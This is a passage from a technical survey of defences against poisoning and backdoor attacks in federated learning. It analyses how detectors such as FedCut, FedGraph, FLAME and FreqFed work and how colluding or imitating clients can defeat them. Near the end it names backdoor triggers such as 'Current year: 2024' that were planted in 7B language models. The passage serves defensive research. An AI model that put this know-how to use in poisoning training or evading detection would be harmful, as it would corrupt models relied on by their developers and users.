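*A Whole-Process Certifiably Robust Aggregation Method Against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) keeps FoolsGold's similarity test and pardoning step but adds protection against malicious clients that go undetected. The server replaces the average with a weighted geometric median, the point with the smallest weighted total distance to all the updates. It then limits the size of the result and adds random noise.

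### Flagging cliques instead of keeping them

Anastasiadis and Refanidis (2025), in *Defending Federated Learning from Collaborative Poisoning Attacks*, use cliques in the opposite way to Sniper, flagging tight ones as malicious. In every round, their server finds the K clients closest to each client, by Euclidean distance between updates to the last layer. After the final round, it counts how often each client appeared on another's list. It joins two clients if the count is above a threshold, searches the resulting graph for cliques and flags their members. The final threshold is lower for larger cliques, because a large clique is less likely to arise by chance.

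They tested the method on medical records, with the aim of predicting strokes, and on simulated bank transactions, with the aim of detecting fraud. In each case they divided the data among 30 clients, made three to seven of them malicious and trained for ten rounds. The malicious clients changed the labels of one kind of record. In the stroke data, for example, they marked males with the work type "children" as stroke cases. Anastasiadis and Refanidis tried five values of K for each number of malicious clients, which makes 25 results per data set. Added together, the results give these rates:

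| Data | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Bank transactions | 95% | 15% |
| Stroke records | 91% | 4% |

(The paper's own averages for the true positive rate are 94 and 96 per cent, which do not quite match its individual results.)

The results depend heavily on K, which the averages don't show. With seven malicious clients in the bank data, the method made no mistakes when K was 5 or 6. When K was 8, it flagged 19 clients, 12 of them honest. When K was 4, it found only two of the seven malicious clients. Each colluder then has six accomplices but only four places on its nearest-neighbour list, so many pairs of colluders cannot appear on each other's lists in every round. When K is large, honest clients with slightly similar data can keep appearing on one another's lists, because every client has K nearest neighbours, however far away they are.

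Anastasiadis and Refanidis suggest setting K a little above the expected number of malicious clients, but a real server does not know that number. They also chose the constants in their threshold formulas by trying different values of K and numbers of malicious clients, so the method may do worse on new data. The server looks for malicious clients only after training has finished, when their updates are already in the model, though Anastasiadis and Refanidis note that it could check earlier.

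They also warn that the computation grows exponentially with the number of clients. That is the worst case for the clique search, which covers only clients the server already suspects, so the search should stay small unless many honest clients pass the first threshold.

### Cutting a spanning tree

A spanning tree avoids the clique problem. It connects all the clients with as few edges as possible, and the server can quickly find the one with the greatest total edge weight. *Leveraging Spanning Tree to Detect Colluding Attackers in Federated Learning* (Ranjan, 2022), a short workshop paper, introduced the idea of using such a tree to find colluders. *Securing Federated Learning against Overwhelming Collusive Attackers* (Ranjan, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) describes the method in full. The method weights each edge by the correlation between two updates, a measure closely related to cosine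 similarity.

Suppose clients A, B and C are honest and D and E are malicious. The correlations are 0.9 for D and E, 0.6 for A and B, 0.5 for B and C, 0.4 for A and C, 0.2 for B and D, and less than 0.2 for all other pairs. The server then proceeds as follows:

1. It adds edges from the heaviest down, skipping any edge that would close a loop. It takes D–E, A–B and B–C, skips A–C and finishes with B–D.
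2. It removes the lightest edge in the tree, B–D, which leaves two smaller trees.
3. It compares the average edge weight in the two trees, which is 0.55 for A, B and C and 0.9 for D and E.
4. It flags the tree with the higher average, so D and E are out.

Ranjan and colleagues prove that this method finds exactly the malicious clients if any two malicious clients are more correlated than any two honest ones, and any two honest clients are more correlated than any malicious client is with an honest one. They acknowledge that some pairs in their own data do not meet this condition.

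One unusual honest client can make the method fail. If C's correlations with the other clients were at most 0.1, the lightest edge in the tree would be the one that joins C to the rest. Removing it would separate C from A, B, D and E. The paper does not define the average edge weight of a single client, but if it counts as zero, the server would flag the other four and keep only C. The method also flags some clients even when nobody is malicious, because it always cuts the tree and flags one side. Ranjan and colleagues assume at least two attackers.

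The tests of the method used 50 clients and two datasets, one of handwritten digits and one of pictures of clothing. The malicious clients, which made up 10 to 70 per cent of the federation, swapped the labels of two classes, such as T-shirts and trousers. With the method in place, the attack success rate after 30 rounds was always 0 per cent on the digits and at most 3 per cent on the clothing. With plain averaging and 70 per cent malicious clients, it was 96 per cent on the digits and 72 per cent on the clothing. The results for small shares of malicious clients are weaker evidence for the method, because at 30 per cent or below the attack barely worked on the digits even without a defence.

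Detection was less consistent than those success rates suggest. On the clothing images, the method first identified every attacker anywhere from round 2 to round 29. Ranjan and colleagues do not report how many honest clients it flagged, although test accuracy stayed steady as the number of attackers grew.

FoolsGold did badly in the same experiments. With 70 per cent malicious clients, the attack succeeded 100 per cent of the time on the digits and 76 per cent on the clothing, slightly worse than with no defence. Yet in Fung and colleagues' test, FoolsGold succeeded against 990 sybils. The most likely explanation is the difference in the honest clients' data. In Fung and colleagues' test, each honest client held a different digit, so honest updates were very unlike one another. In Ranjan and colleagues' test, most clients held a mixture of classes, which makes honest updates more alike and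 the malicious ones less distinctive. Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold on fully mixed data and found an attack success rate below 1 per cent, but they used only five sybils against ten honest clients. FoolsGold's strength against a large malicious majority may therefore depend on honest clients having very different data.

Later work from the same group, Ranjan's *Robust Federated Learning Against Targeted Attackers using Model Updates Correlation*, acknowledges that similarity-based methods are limited against distributed attacks, in which each colluder plants a different part of the backdoor. It adds a separate algorithm for these attacks, based on how far updates diverge.

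### Four patterns of attack

Gu and colleagues divide attacks into four patterns, which help to show when each assumption holds. They start from the average of the honest updates and suppose that every honest update lies within some distance κ of it. The more the clients' data differ, the larger κ is. The patterns are:

- **Scattered attackers** send updates farther than κ from the honest average and far from one another. An example is a group of malicious clients that each send large random numbers.
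- **Distant colluders** also send updates farther than κ from the honest average, but their updates form one or more tight groups. For example, they may all send the same vector.
- **Imitators** stay within κ of the honest average and send nearly identical updates. They may all copy one honest client, which gives that client's data far too much influence.
- **Mixtures** combine any of these.

| Pattern | Are malicious updates outliers? | Are they too much alike? |
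|---|---|---|
| Scattered attackers | Yes | No |
| Distant colluders | Yes | Yes, within each group |
| Imitators | No | Yes |
| Mixtures | Some of them | Some of them |

Only distant colluders fit both assumptions. A server that expects every pattern needs both tests, because looking only for outliers misses imitators and looking only for look-alikes misses scattered attackers. Even both tests would miss a malicious update that is neither an outlier nor a close copy of another. Xu and colleagues designed an attack that produces such updates, and FoolsGold did not identify the malicious client in any of their six settings.

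The same attack can fit different patterns in different experiments. Gu and colleagues classify label flipping as a scattered attack because the malicious updates were far apart in their test. Ranjan and colleagues found that label flippers' updates were usually more alike than those of honest clients. The two teams trained different models and measured similarity differently, Gu's by distance and Ranjan's by correlation. A detector's designer therefore cannot choose the right assumption from the name of an attack alone.

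### What "keep the largest group" assumes

Many detectors keep the largest group. FedCut, for example, divides the graph into communities and treats the one with the most clients as honest, while FLAME accepts a group only if it contains more than half of the clients. This rule is a form of the outlier assumption that applies to any group, whether or not it is a clique.

Gu and colleagues give an example with 70 honest clients and 30 malicious ones. When the attackers' updates are scattered, the honest clients form one group of 70 and each attacker is in a group of its own. When the attackers all send the same vector, the graph splits into groups of 70 and 30. The largest group is the honest one in both cases.

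The result reverses when the 30 attackers copy one honest client, because they and that client then form the largest group. Their 31 updates are so close together that the differences between the other 69 honest clients look large by comparison, and each of those clients ends up in its own group. FedCut therefore checks for imitators before applying the rule. If the graph splits into more groups than half the number of clients, FedCut in effect switches to the look-alike assumption and treats any group with several members as malicious.

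The rule can also fail if the detector looks for the wrong number of groups. In a simplified test, Gu and colleagues represented each update by a single number. Ten honest clients sent values around 0.1, and eight colluders sent values around −2. The detector used k-means, a standard clustering method that divides points into a fixed number of groups, here two. The result after filtering still pointed in the honest direction in 99.0 per cent of runs. When four colluders sent values around −2 and the other four sent values around 4, that share fell to 3.5 per cent.

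The honest values are closer to −2 than to 4, so dividing the clients into two groups tends to put the ten honest clients with the four colluders at −2. That group is the larger one, and its average is about −0.5, which points the wrong way. This happens even though the honest clients are a majority of all clients and form the largest natural group.

Honest clients may form several groups. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model together and four are malicious. The 16 honest hospitals fall into groups of six, five and five because they treat different kinds of patients. A server that keeps only the largest group removes all four malicious hospitals but also ten honest ones. Its true positive rate for detecting malicious hospitals is 100 per cent, but its false positive rate is 63 per cent, and the model learns from only one kind of hospital.

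If six of the 20 hospitals are malicious and work together, they could form the largest group, because the 14 honest hospitals might split into groups of five, five and four. The server would then keep all six malicious hospitals and remove every honest one, even though 70 per cent of the hospitals are honest.

The largest honest group therefore has to be bigger than any malicious group, which an honest majority does not guarantee. If the honest clients split into g groups of equal size, a single group of colluders becomes the largest once it contains more than 1/(g + 1) of all clients. The limit is one half when all honest clients form a single group, one third when they form two and one quarter when they form three. A rule like FLAME's, which requires a group to contain more than half of all clients, would reject the six malicious hospitals, but it would also reject every honest group.

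Switching to the look-alike assumption may not solve the problem, because a tight group of similar hospitals may look like a group of colluders. The risk depends on how closely honest updates agree. When Fung and colleagues gave all honest clients the same mixture of data, random differences in training still kept their updates distinct from those of the sybils, which shared the same wrong labels. But Anastasiadis and Refanidis found that some cliques in their experiments consisted of honest clients grouped by chance.

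## How does community detection find several colluding groups?

A detector that always divides the clients into two groups assumes that all the malicious clients belong to one of them. Colluders can break this assumption by splitting up. In the one-dimensional test from the previous section, with ten honest clients and eight colluders, k-means coped with one colluding group but almost always failed against two. Gu and colleagues designed FedCut to estimate the number of groups before dividing the clients. They ran each version of the test 1,000 times and counted how often the filtered result pointed in the honest direction:

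| Attack | k-means | Krum | FedCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered attackers | 70.5% | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| One colluding group | 99.0% | 34.5% | 99.0% |
| Two colluding groups | 3.5% | 86.1% | 99.6% |
| Imitators | 33.7% | 29.6% | 98.7% |
| Mixture | 85.6% | 59.5% | 95.9% |

FedCut's 99.6 per cent against two groups is less impressive than it looks, because the groups' values, around −2 and 4, partly cancel out. The plain average of all 18 clients is about 0.5, which is already in the right direction. K-means did worse than no defence. The test with one group is harder because the plain average is about −0.8.

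### The normalised cut

FedCut treats the search for colluders as community detection, the problem of dividing a graph into communities whose members have stronger ties to one another than to everyone else. An obvious approach is to cut the graph where the edges have the least total weight. But this tends to split off single clients, because one client has few edges to cut. The normalised cut corrects for this by dividing the weight cut around each group by the group's total weight:

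$$\mathrm{Ncut}(B_1,\dots,B_c)=\sum_{i=1}^{c}\frac{W(B_i,\overline{B_i})}{\mathrm{Vol}(B_i)}$$

B₁ to B_c are the groups, W is the total weight of the edges between a group and the rest of the graph, and Vol is the sum of the weights in the group's rows of the adjacency matrix. A low value means the groups have weak ties to one another compared with their size.

Suppose A, B, C and D are honest, D has unusual data, and E and F are colluders. The weights are:

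- 0.6 between any two of A, B and C
- 0.15 between D and each of A, B and C
- 0.9 between E and F
- 0.1 between any honest client and any colluder.

Each client also has a weight of 1 to itself, because the Gaussian kernel that FedCut uses gives 1 when the distance is zero. The server could make either of these cuts:

| Clients split off | Weight cut | Normalised cut |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.65 | 0.65/1.65 + 0.65/12.25 = 0.45 |
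| E and F | 0.80 | 0.80/4.60 + 0.80/9.30 = 0.26 |

Splitting off D cuts less weight, but the normalised cut favours splitting off the two colluders.

The server cannot use the normalised cut to choose the number of groups. A single group containing everyone always scores zero, the best possible score, and dividing the six clients into A–B–C, D and E–F scores 0.71, which is worse than the best division into two. FedCut therefore uses another method to find the number of groups.

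### From the graph to eigenvectors

There are far too many possible divisions to try them all, so FedCut uses a standard shortcut from linear algebra. It first divides each weight by the square root of the two clients' total weights multiplied together:

$$L_{ij}=\frac{A_{ij}}{\sqrt{D_i D_j}}, \qquad D_i=\sum_j A_{ij}$$

The result is the normalised adjacency matrix. An eigenvector of this matrix is a list of numbers, one per client, that the matrix scales by a single factor, called the eigenvalue.

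If the graph consists of c pieces with no edges between them, exactly c eigenvalues equal 1, and the matching eigenvectors show which client belongs to which piece. When weak edges join the pieces, the first eigenvalue is still 1, the next c − 1 fall slightly below it, and the eigenvectors change only a little.

In the six-client example, the eigenvalues are 1, 0.74, 0.55, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.04. The largest gap lies between the third and the fourth, which suggests three groups. The first three eigenvectors, scaled so that A's value is 1, are:

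| Client | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.80 | 0.32 | −4.76 |
| E and F | 0.95 | −1.71 | 0.44 |

The second eigenvector separates the colluders from the honest clients, and the third separates D from everyone else. Each client now has three numbers, which k-means can easily use to sort the clients into three groups. The server keeps A, B and C and removes both colluders, but it also removes D.

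FedCut may miss the division with the lowest normalised cut, although Gu and colleagues maintain that it is guaranteed to find it. Their proof does not support this guarantee because it lets the numbers that describe group membership take any real value, whereas a client is either in a group or not. K-means turns these numbers back into groups, but the result may not be the best division. In practice the shortcut works well when the groups are clearly separate.

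### FedCut step by step

In every round, the server does the following:

1. It builds a graph from the current updates with each of several values of σ, the Gaussian kernel's parameter.
2. For each σ, it calculates the eigenvalues of the normalised matrix and records the size and position of the largest gap. It prefers the σ with the largest gap of all.
3. If that gap indicates more groups than half the number of clients, it suspects imitators, divides the clients into that many groups and marks every group with more than one member.
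4. It then chooses the σ with the largest gap among those that indicate fewer groups than half the number of clients. The position of this gap becomes c, the final number of groups.
5. It rebuilds the graph with this σ, sets the marked clients' edges to zero and normalises the matrix.
6. It averages this matrix with those from all earlier rounds.
7. It applies k-means to the first c eigenvectors of the averaged matrix and keeps the group with the most clients.

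The reason for choosing σ by the size of the gap is stability. If noise changes the matrix by an amount ‖E‖ and the gap is δ, Gu and colleagues give this limit on the change in the eigenvectors:

$$\|Y-\tilde{Y}\|\le\frac{4\|E\|}{\delta-\sqrt{2}\,\|E\|}$$

For example, noise of 0.05 can change the eigenvectors by up to 0.24 when the gap is 0.9, but by up to 0.87 when it is 0.3.

A large gap does not guarantee that σ is well chosen. When σ is very large, every weight is close to 1, the whole federation looks like one group, and the gap after the first eigenvalue is close to 1 regardless of which clients are malicious. Gu and colleagues noticed that clustering became less accurate at extreme values of σ even though the gap stayed large. They therefore limited σ to between 1 and about 32 for two of their data sets and to between 0.1 and about 32 for the third. FedCut thus avoids using a fixed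 σ but still needs a range for it, which a real server would have to choose without knowing which clients are malicious.

Calculating the eigenvalues adds little to the server's computation. With K clients, it takes roughly K³ operations for each σ, or about a million for 100 clients. Comparing the updates takes much longer when they have millions of entries.

### What the position of the gap reveals

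Gu and colleagues show where the gap is in the previous section's example of 70 honest clients with similar data and 30 malicious clients.

| Attack | Position of largest gap | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Scattered attackers | 31 | 70 honest clients together, 30 attackers each alone |
| One colluding group | 2 | 70 honest clients, 30 colluders |
| Imitators of one honest client | 70 | 30 imitators with the client they copy, 69 honest clients each alone |

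They also tested a mixture of five attackers who sent random updates, five who all sent the same vector and 20 imitators. They found the gap at 80 and explain it as 79 single clients and one group of imitators. By that reasoning, the five identical updates should also form one group, which would put the gap at 76. Both numbers are well above 50, the threshold that triggers the search for imitators.

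### Who gets cut off with the imitators

The imitators' group has 31 members, including the honest client they copy. Step 3 marks every member of any group with more than one member, and the algorithm does not distinguish the original from the copies. Step 5 then sets the honest client's edges to zero along with those of its imitators.

Losing even one honest client out of 70 matters if that client is the only hospital with data on a rare disease, because the model loses those data. The attackers also choose whom to copy, and Gu and colleagues assume that the attackers can see every client's update, so they could use FedCut to remove a particular honest client.

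The published algorithm also takes the final number of groups from the graph as it was before the marked clients lost their edges. This can fail when the only attackers are imitators, because all 100 updates then lie fairly close together and a large σ can make them look like a single group. K-means then puts every client in that group, and the imitators' updates are included in the average again. The code used in the experiments may well avoid this problem.

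Small groups of honest clients can trigger the same rule. Suppose 20 hospitals train a model and none is malicious. Twelve of them form six pairs, each with nearly identical patients, and the other eight all differ. If the preferred σ separates these 14 groups, the gap is at 14, which is more than half of 20, so FedCut marks the 12 paired hospitals as imitators. Honest clients that form larger groups avoid this rule because there are fewer groups in total, but the server then keeps only the largest group.

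### Experiments on trained models

Gu and colleagues tested FedCut on images of handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small colour photographs. The first two tests used 100 clients, of which 10, 20 or 30 were malicious. The third used 30 clients, six of them malicious. The models ranged from logistic regression for the digits to AlexNet, a neural network, for the photographs.

They tested FedCut against nine attacks and compared it with eight other defences. Some attacks were simple, such as sending random numbers or training on wrong labels. Others were designed to defeat particular defences, and in one the colluders split into four groups. The other defences included k-means with two groups, Krum, and FLTrust, which compares updates with one that the server trains on its own clean data.

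The table gives the final model's accuracy with the largest number of attackers. The averages cover the nine attacks and a run with no attack. In the heterogeneous setting, a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1 gave clients very different mixtures of classes.

| Images | Client data | FedCut, average | FedCut, worst case | K-means, average | Best other defence, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Similar | 92.2% | 91.9% | 75.7% | 90.1% |
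| Digits | Heterogeneous | 91.5% | 89.5% | 72.7% | 86.3% |
| Clothing | Similar | 89.4% | 87.5% | 75.3% | 85.5% |
| Clothing | Heterogeneous | 87.9% | 82.1% | 64.7% | 83.1% |
| Photographs | Similar | 66.7% | 63.1% | 44.1% | 56.7% |
| Photographs | Heterogeneous | 62.3% | 54.8% | 31.4% | 36.9% |

FedCut had the best average accuracy in all six rows, and its worst results were much better than those of the other defences. When clients had similar data, every other defence fell below 77 per cent on the clothing images under at least one attack.

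FedCut lost some accuracy under attack when the data were heterogeneous. On the photographs, its accuracy fell from 66.7 per cent without an attack to 54.8 per cent when malicious clients trained on wrong labels. It was also not the best defence against every attack, although Gu and colleagues suggest that it was. With 20 attackers and heterogeneous digits, wrong labels reduced FedCut's accuracy to 85.4 per cent, while the geometric median reached 90.0 per cent.

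A separate test varied the number of colluding groups. Thirty attackers split into two to five groups, and the clients had similar digits:

| Colluding groups | K-means | Krum | FedCut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46.4% | 90.8% | 91.8% |
| 3 | 49.5% | 90.6% | 91.8% |
| 4 | 43.2% | 90.3% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 51.9% | 90.7% | 91.9% |

Splitting colluders into several groups defeats k-means but hardly affects Krum, because a colluder in a group of seven has only six close neighbours, far fewer than Krum takes into account. Krum did far worse against an attack designed to defeat it, with an accuracy of 41.1 per cent on the digits. FedCut's main advantage is therefore that no attack in the tests made it collapse, since Krum can also handle several groups.

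Earlier rounds seem to matter most when clients' data differ. Gu and colleagues also tested a version of FedCut that used only the current round. With heterogeneous data and 30 attackers, its accuracy fell as low as 31.7 per cent under one attack.

These figures measure the model's performance, not the detector's. When clients have similar data, a server can exclude many honest ones with little effect on accuracy, so an accurate model does not show that the detector kept them. Gu and colleagues report that FedCut classified 99.9 per cent of clients correctly when clients had similar digit data, compared with 87.5 per cent for k-means, but they do not give separate true and false positive rates. None of the nine attacks planted a backdoor, and FedCut's results provide little evidence about attacks that leave ordinary accuracy intact.

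### What the convergence theorem assumes

Gu and colleagues also prove that training with FedCut converges if fewer than half of the clients are malicious. Their proof again uses κ as the limit on how far honest updates lie from their average, and assumes that any malicious update outside that limit is more than Cκ away, where C is much larger than 1.

The value of C determines how well the graph separates the groups. In the proof, two honest clients have an edge weight of at least

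$$Z=\exp(-2\kappa^2/\sigma^2)$$

and clients from different groups have a weight of at most Z to the power C²/4. If κ is half of σ, Z is about 0.61. With C = 6, the weight between groups is at most 0.01, so the groups are almost separate. With C = 2, it can be as high as 0.61, the same as between two honest clients.

The theorem therefore does not cover an attacker who sends updates just outside κ. Heterogeneous data make the assumption harder to meet because κ grows, so malicious updates have to be farther away to satisfy it, and attackers have no reason to send such updates.

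Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee requires a strongly convex loss function, roughly one shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Logistic regression can satisfy this, but the neural networks in the experiments do not. With such a loss, the theorem still allows a final error that grows with κ² and does not disappear with more training.

### Modularity and the Louvain method

Modularity is another way to score a division of a graph. It compares the edges inside each group with the number that chance would produce. Fortunato and Barthélemy, in *Resolution limit in community detection*, give a formula equivalent to

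$$Q=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{s}\left(l_s-\frac{d_s^2}{4L}\right)$$

where the sum runs over the groups, l_s is the number of edges inside group s, L is the number of edges in the whole graph, and d_s is the sum of the members' degrees. A node's degree is its number of edges. In a weighted graph, total weights replace these counts. A single group containing everyone scores zero, as with the normalised cut, but here a higher score is better. The division with the highest modularity therefore also determines the number of groups.

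Finding that division exactly is impractical for large graphs. The Louvain method finds a good one quickly:

1. Each client starts in a group of its own.
2. The server considers the clients one by one and moves each to the neighbouring group that raises modularity most, if any move raises it.
3. When no move helps, it merges each group into a single node, adds up the edge weights between groups and starts again.
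4. It stops when modularity no longer rises.

In *Learning to Collaborate Over Graphs*, Elbakary, Ben Issaid and Bennis (2025) use the Louvain method to decide which clients should learn from one another. They aim to give each client a model suited to its own data, and their experiments include no attackers. In one experiment, 30 clients each held two classes of image, and the server divided a sample of 15 into communities. Clients with the same classes tended to be in the same community. The server found three communities of six, five and four clients in round 50, and two of nine and six in round 100.

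All of these clients were honest. A server that used the same communities to detect attackers and kept only the largest would have excluded nine of the 15 clients in round 50 and six in round 100. Published poisoning defences that use modularity or the Louvain method are hard to find, although one may well exist. FedCut uses the normalised cut instead.

### The resolution limit

Maximising modularity can miss small groups even when they are obvious. Fortunato and Barthélemy give the example of 30 cliques of five nodes each, arranged in a ring with a single edge between neighbours. The natural division, with each clique as its own group, has a modularity of 0.876. Merging neighbouring cliques into pairs raises it to 0.888, so a method that maximises modularity would wrongly prefer the pairs.

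This happens because the expected number of edges between two small groups shrinks as the whole graph grows. When it falls below one, a single real edge is more than chance would produce. Two groups merge whenever the number of edges between them is greater than

$$\frac{d_1 d_2}{2L}$$

Modularity cannot separate two equal groups with fewer than √(L/2) internal edges each if one edge joins them to each other and one edge joins each to the rest of the graph. With more edges to the outside, this limit can rise to L/4.

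The formula applies to small graphs too. Another of Fortunato and Barthélemy's examples has only 50 nodes, in two cliques of 20 and two of 5. Maximising modularity merges the two small cliques. If one of them consisted of honest clients and the other of colluders, the server would have to treat both alike.

Merging is harmless when both small groups are malicious. Suppose 70 honest clients have weights of 0.6 to one another, two groups of five colluders have weights of 0.95 within each group, and all other pairs have weights of 0.1. The total weight between the two colluding groups is 2.5, which is above the formula's limit of about 1.0, so they merge. The total weight between the ten colluders and the honest clients is 70, which is below the limit of about 109 for that pair of groups, so they stay apart. A server that keeps the largest group still removes every colluder.

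The available remedies are all incomplete. *Community Detection via Maximization of Modularity and Its Variants* (2015) notes that suitable edge weights can greatly improve the resolution, which is a reason to use weighted client graphs rather than ones that only record whether an edge exists. Some versions of modularity also have a parameter that can be adjusted to favour smaller or larger groups. Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that these versions merge small groups at low settings and split large ones at high settings. When group sizes varied widely, no setting avoided both errors. This could easily happen with a large honest majority and a few small groups of colluders.

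The survey *Community detection in graphs* (2009) describes modularity as extremely sensitive to individual connections. This is a particular problem for thresholded client graphs, because a small change in similarity can add or remove an edge.

### When no method can find the groups

The resolution limit is a weakness of modularity, so another method may still find groups that modularity misses. But some graphs contain too little information for any method to find the groups. *Community detection in networks with unequal groups* (2015) describes when this happens in random graphs with groups of equal size. For two such groups, there is a threshold below which no method does better than random guessing.

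The standard formula for the threshold uses a, the number of nodes times the probability of an edge within a group, and b, the number of nodes times the probability of an edge between groups. The two groups are detectable only if

$$(a-b)^2>2(a+b)$$

Suppose a graph has 100 nodes, with an edge between 7 per cent of pairs in the same group and 3 per cent of pairs in different groups. Then a is 7 and b is 3, so the left side is 16 and the right side is 20. Nodes have more neighbours in their own group, but the difference is too small for anyone to tell which group they belong to.

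Client graphs are usually much denser than this. With 50 clients and edge probabilities of 80 and 30 per cent, the left side is 625 and the right side is 110. The formula is only a rough guide here, because it describes very large graphs whose nodes each have only a few edges. It also assumes two groups of equal size, whereas most defences assume that malicious clients are a minority.

For dense graphs, a result about the spectral modularity method is more suitable. This method finds groups from the eigenvectors of a matrix based on modularity. According to *Universal Phase Transition in Community Detectability under a Stochastic Block Model* (2014), it separates two large groups, whatever their relative sizes, if the probability of an edge between them is below √(p₁p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities of an edge within each group. If 40 per cent of honest pairs and 90 per cent of malicious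 pairs have an edge, the threshold is 60 per cent.

For a small graph with only two groups, Fortunato and Barthélemy's formula leads to a similar condition. Separating the groups gives higher modularity than merging them if there are fewer than 2√(l₁l₂) edges between them, where l₁ and l₂ are the numbers of edges inside each group. Suppose six honest clients have 10 edges among themselves and four colluders have all six possible edges. Separating them then gives higher modularity if at most 15 of the 24 possible edges between the groups exist.

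Both thresholds for random graphs assume that edges form independently, which is not true of client graphs. If two clients' updates are both very similar to a third, they are likely to be similar to each other. The thresholds also assume fixed edge probabilities, but an attacker can change these by sending updates closer to the honest ones.

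## How does a detector that uses each client's position in the graph work?

The detectors described so far sort clients into groups and then decide which group to trust. FedGraph, the detector by Chen and colleagues, adds a step in between. It describes each client by its position in the graph, for instance by how many neighbours it has, and looks for a position that most clients share. (Other, unrelated systems also use the name FedGraph.)

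### From graph to fingerprint

In every round, the server does the following:

1. It calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of updates and joins two clients if the result is above 0.8.
2. It calculates three centrality measures for each client. Degree is the number of neighbours, betweenness reflects how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and closeness reflects how near it is to everyone else. Together, the three numbers are the client's fingerprint.
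3. It runs a clustering algorithm called HDBSCAN on the fingerprints. The algorithm finds one large cluster and labels every client outside it an outlier.
4. It gives outliers zero weight and averages the other updates. HDBSCAN also scores how firmly each client belongs to the cluster, and clients with higher scores get more weight.

Chen and colleagues published the fingerprints of ten clients, four of them malicious, in two examples:

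| | Clients | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 4 malicious | 3 | 0 | 0.33 to 0.36 |
| First example | 6 honest | 5 | 0 | 0.64 to 0.67 |
| Second example | 4 malicious | 3 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Second example | 6 honest | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first example, the malicious clients form one clique, the honest clients form another, and no edge joins the two. In the second, the malicious clients again form a clique, but the honest clients have no edges. The honest clients' updates are too different from one another to pass the threshold, yet their fingerprints are identical because none of them has any neighbours.

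This means FedGraph can work whether or not honest clients resemble one another. Chen and colleagues justify it with the look-alike assumption, which fits the second example but not the first, where every pair of honest clients is also above the threshold. The fingerprints still separate the two groups in the first example. FedGraph actually depends on most clients being honest and on honest clients having similar positions in the graph.

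### How HDBSCAN finds the majority

HDBSCAN looks for regions where points lie close together. It does not need to know the number of clusters in advance, as k-means does, and it does not use one fixed distance to decide which points belong together. FLAME also uses HDBSCAN, with the same settings as FedGraph, and Nguyen and colleagues describe how the algorithm works with those settings:

1. It connects all the points in a spanning tree with the smallest possible total distance.
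2. It starts with every point on its own and merges groups along the edges of the tree, from the shortest edge to the longest. It records each group that forms on the way.
3. It discards every group below a minimum size.
4. It scores the remaining groups by their density and size, and keeps the best one.
5. It labels all the points outside that group as outliers.

In the first example above, the six honest clients have merged into one group by the time the distance reaches about 0.02, and the four malicious clients have merged into another. The two groups merge only at a distance of about 2. The minimum group size is n/2 + 1 for n clients, which is six in this example. Of the recorded groups, only the six honest clients and the whole federation are large enough. The honest group is far denser, so HDBSCAN keeps it and labels the malicious clients as outliers.

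The minimum size makes the detector depend on an honest majority, because a group must contain more than half of the clients to qualify. A malicious minority can never form the accepted cluster on its own, but a malicious majority can, and the server then removes the honest clients. If ten clients split into two groups of five, neither group qualifies and the only candidate is the whole federation. Nguyen and colleagues observed this with FLAME, which accepted every update when exactly half of the clients were malicious and failed when the share was higher.

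The setting also limits how many clients the server can remove. With ten clients, the cluster has at least six members, so there are at most four outliers to remove. Chen and colleagues' main tests have exactly four malicious clients, so for each honest client the server removes, it must keep at least one malicious client. A low false positive rate in these tests therefore follows largely from a high true positive rate.

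An honest majority is not enough if honest clients have different positions in the graph. Suppose three of the six honest clients form a triangle (degree 2), the other three have no edges (degree 0), and the four malicious clients form a clique (degree 3). The triangle is closer in degree to the clique than to the isolated honest clients, so the triangle and the clique merge first and form the accepted cluster. The server keeps all four malicious clients and removes three honest ones.

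### FLAME and FreqFed

Chen and colleagues compare FedGraph mainly with two defences that apply HDBSCAN to the updates without building a graph. FLAME runs HDBSCAN on the cosine distance between each pair of updates (1 minus their cosine similarity). This filter is meant to remove only malicious updates that point in a very different direction from the rest. To deal with those that remain, the server shrinks overlong updates and then adds random noise to the averaged model to weaken any remaining backdoor. The amount of noise is proportional to the median length of the updates.

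The later steps can matter more than the filter. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, 80 of 200 clients were malicious, and each poisoned a different share of its data, between 5 and 20 per cent, so there was no clear gap between malicious and honest updates. The backdoor worked 100 per cent of the time with the filter alone, but never worked with all three steps.

The FLAME paper also reports a "true positive rate", but defines it as the share of flagged clients that are malicious, so its figures cannot be compared with FedGraph's. In a word-prediction test, this rate was 22 per cent, meaning that 78 per cent of the updates FLAME rejected were honest. All the updates it accepted were also honest.

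The other defence, *FreqFed* (Fereidooni, Pegoraro and colleagues, 2023), treats each client's weights as a signal and applies the discrete cosine transform, a method common in data compression. The transform rewrites a table of numbers as a sum of wave patterns, from slow to rapid. The server keeps only each client's slowest patterns, about an eighth of the total, and clusters the clients by the cosine distance between these patterns. It then averages the models in the largest cluster.

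Fereidooni and colleagues chose the slow patterns because they contain most of the signal's energy and because neural networks tend to learn slowly varying functions first. The connection to backdoors is not obvious, since the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary and changing it would change the wave patterns. But all clients start from the same model, so their neurons are in the same order and the server can compare their patterns.

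In its original tests, FreqFed reduced the attack success rate from 100 per cent to 0 when 30 per cent of the clients planted a pixel pattern as a trigger in small images. It also blocked backdoors in word prediction, speaker verification and the detection of malicious network traffic. Like FLAME, it needs most clients to be honest.

### The design of the FedGraph experiments

Chen and colleagues fine-tuned three language models with about seven billion parameters each: LLaMA2-7B-Chat, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In the main experiments, four of the ten clients were malicious. They used one of five attacks, which differ in the trigger:

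| Attack | Trigger |
|---|---|
| BadNets | "BadMagic" at a random place in the prompt |
| MTBA | Any one of "2024", "BadMagic" and "OpenAI" |
| CTBA | All three of those words together |
| Sleeper | "Current year: 2024" at the start |
| VPI | "Discussing OpenAI" at the start |

The attacker had one of four goals:

- **Misclassification:** the model labels film reviews as negative.
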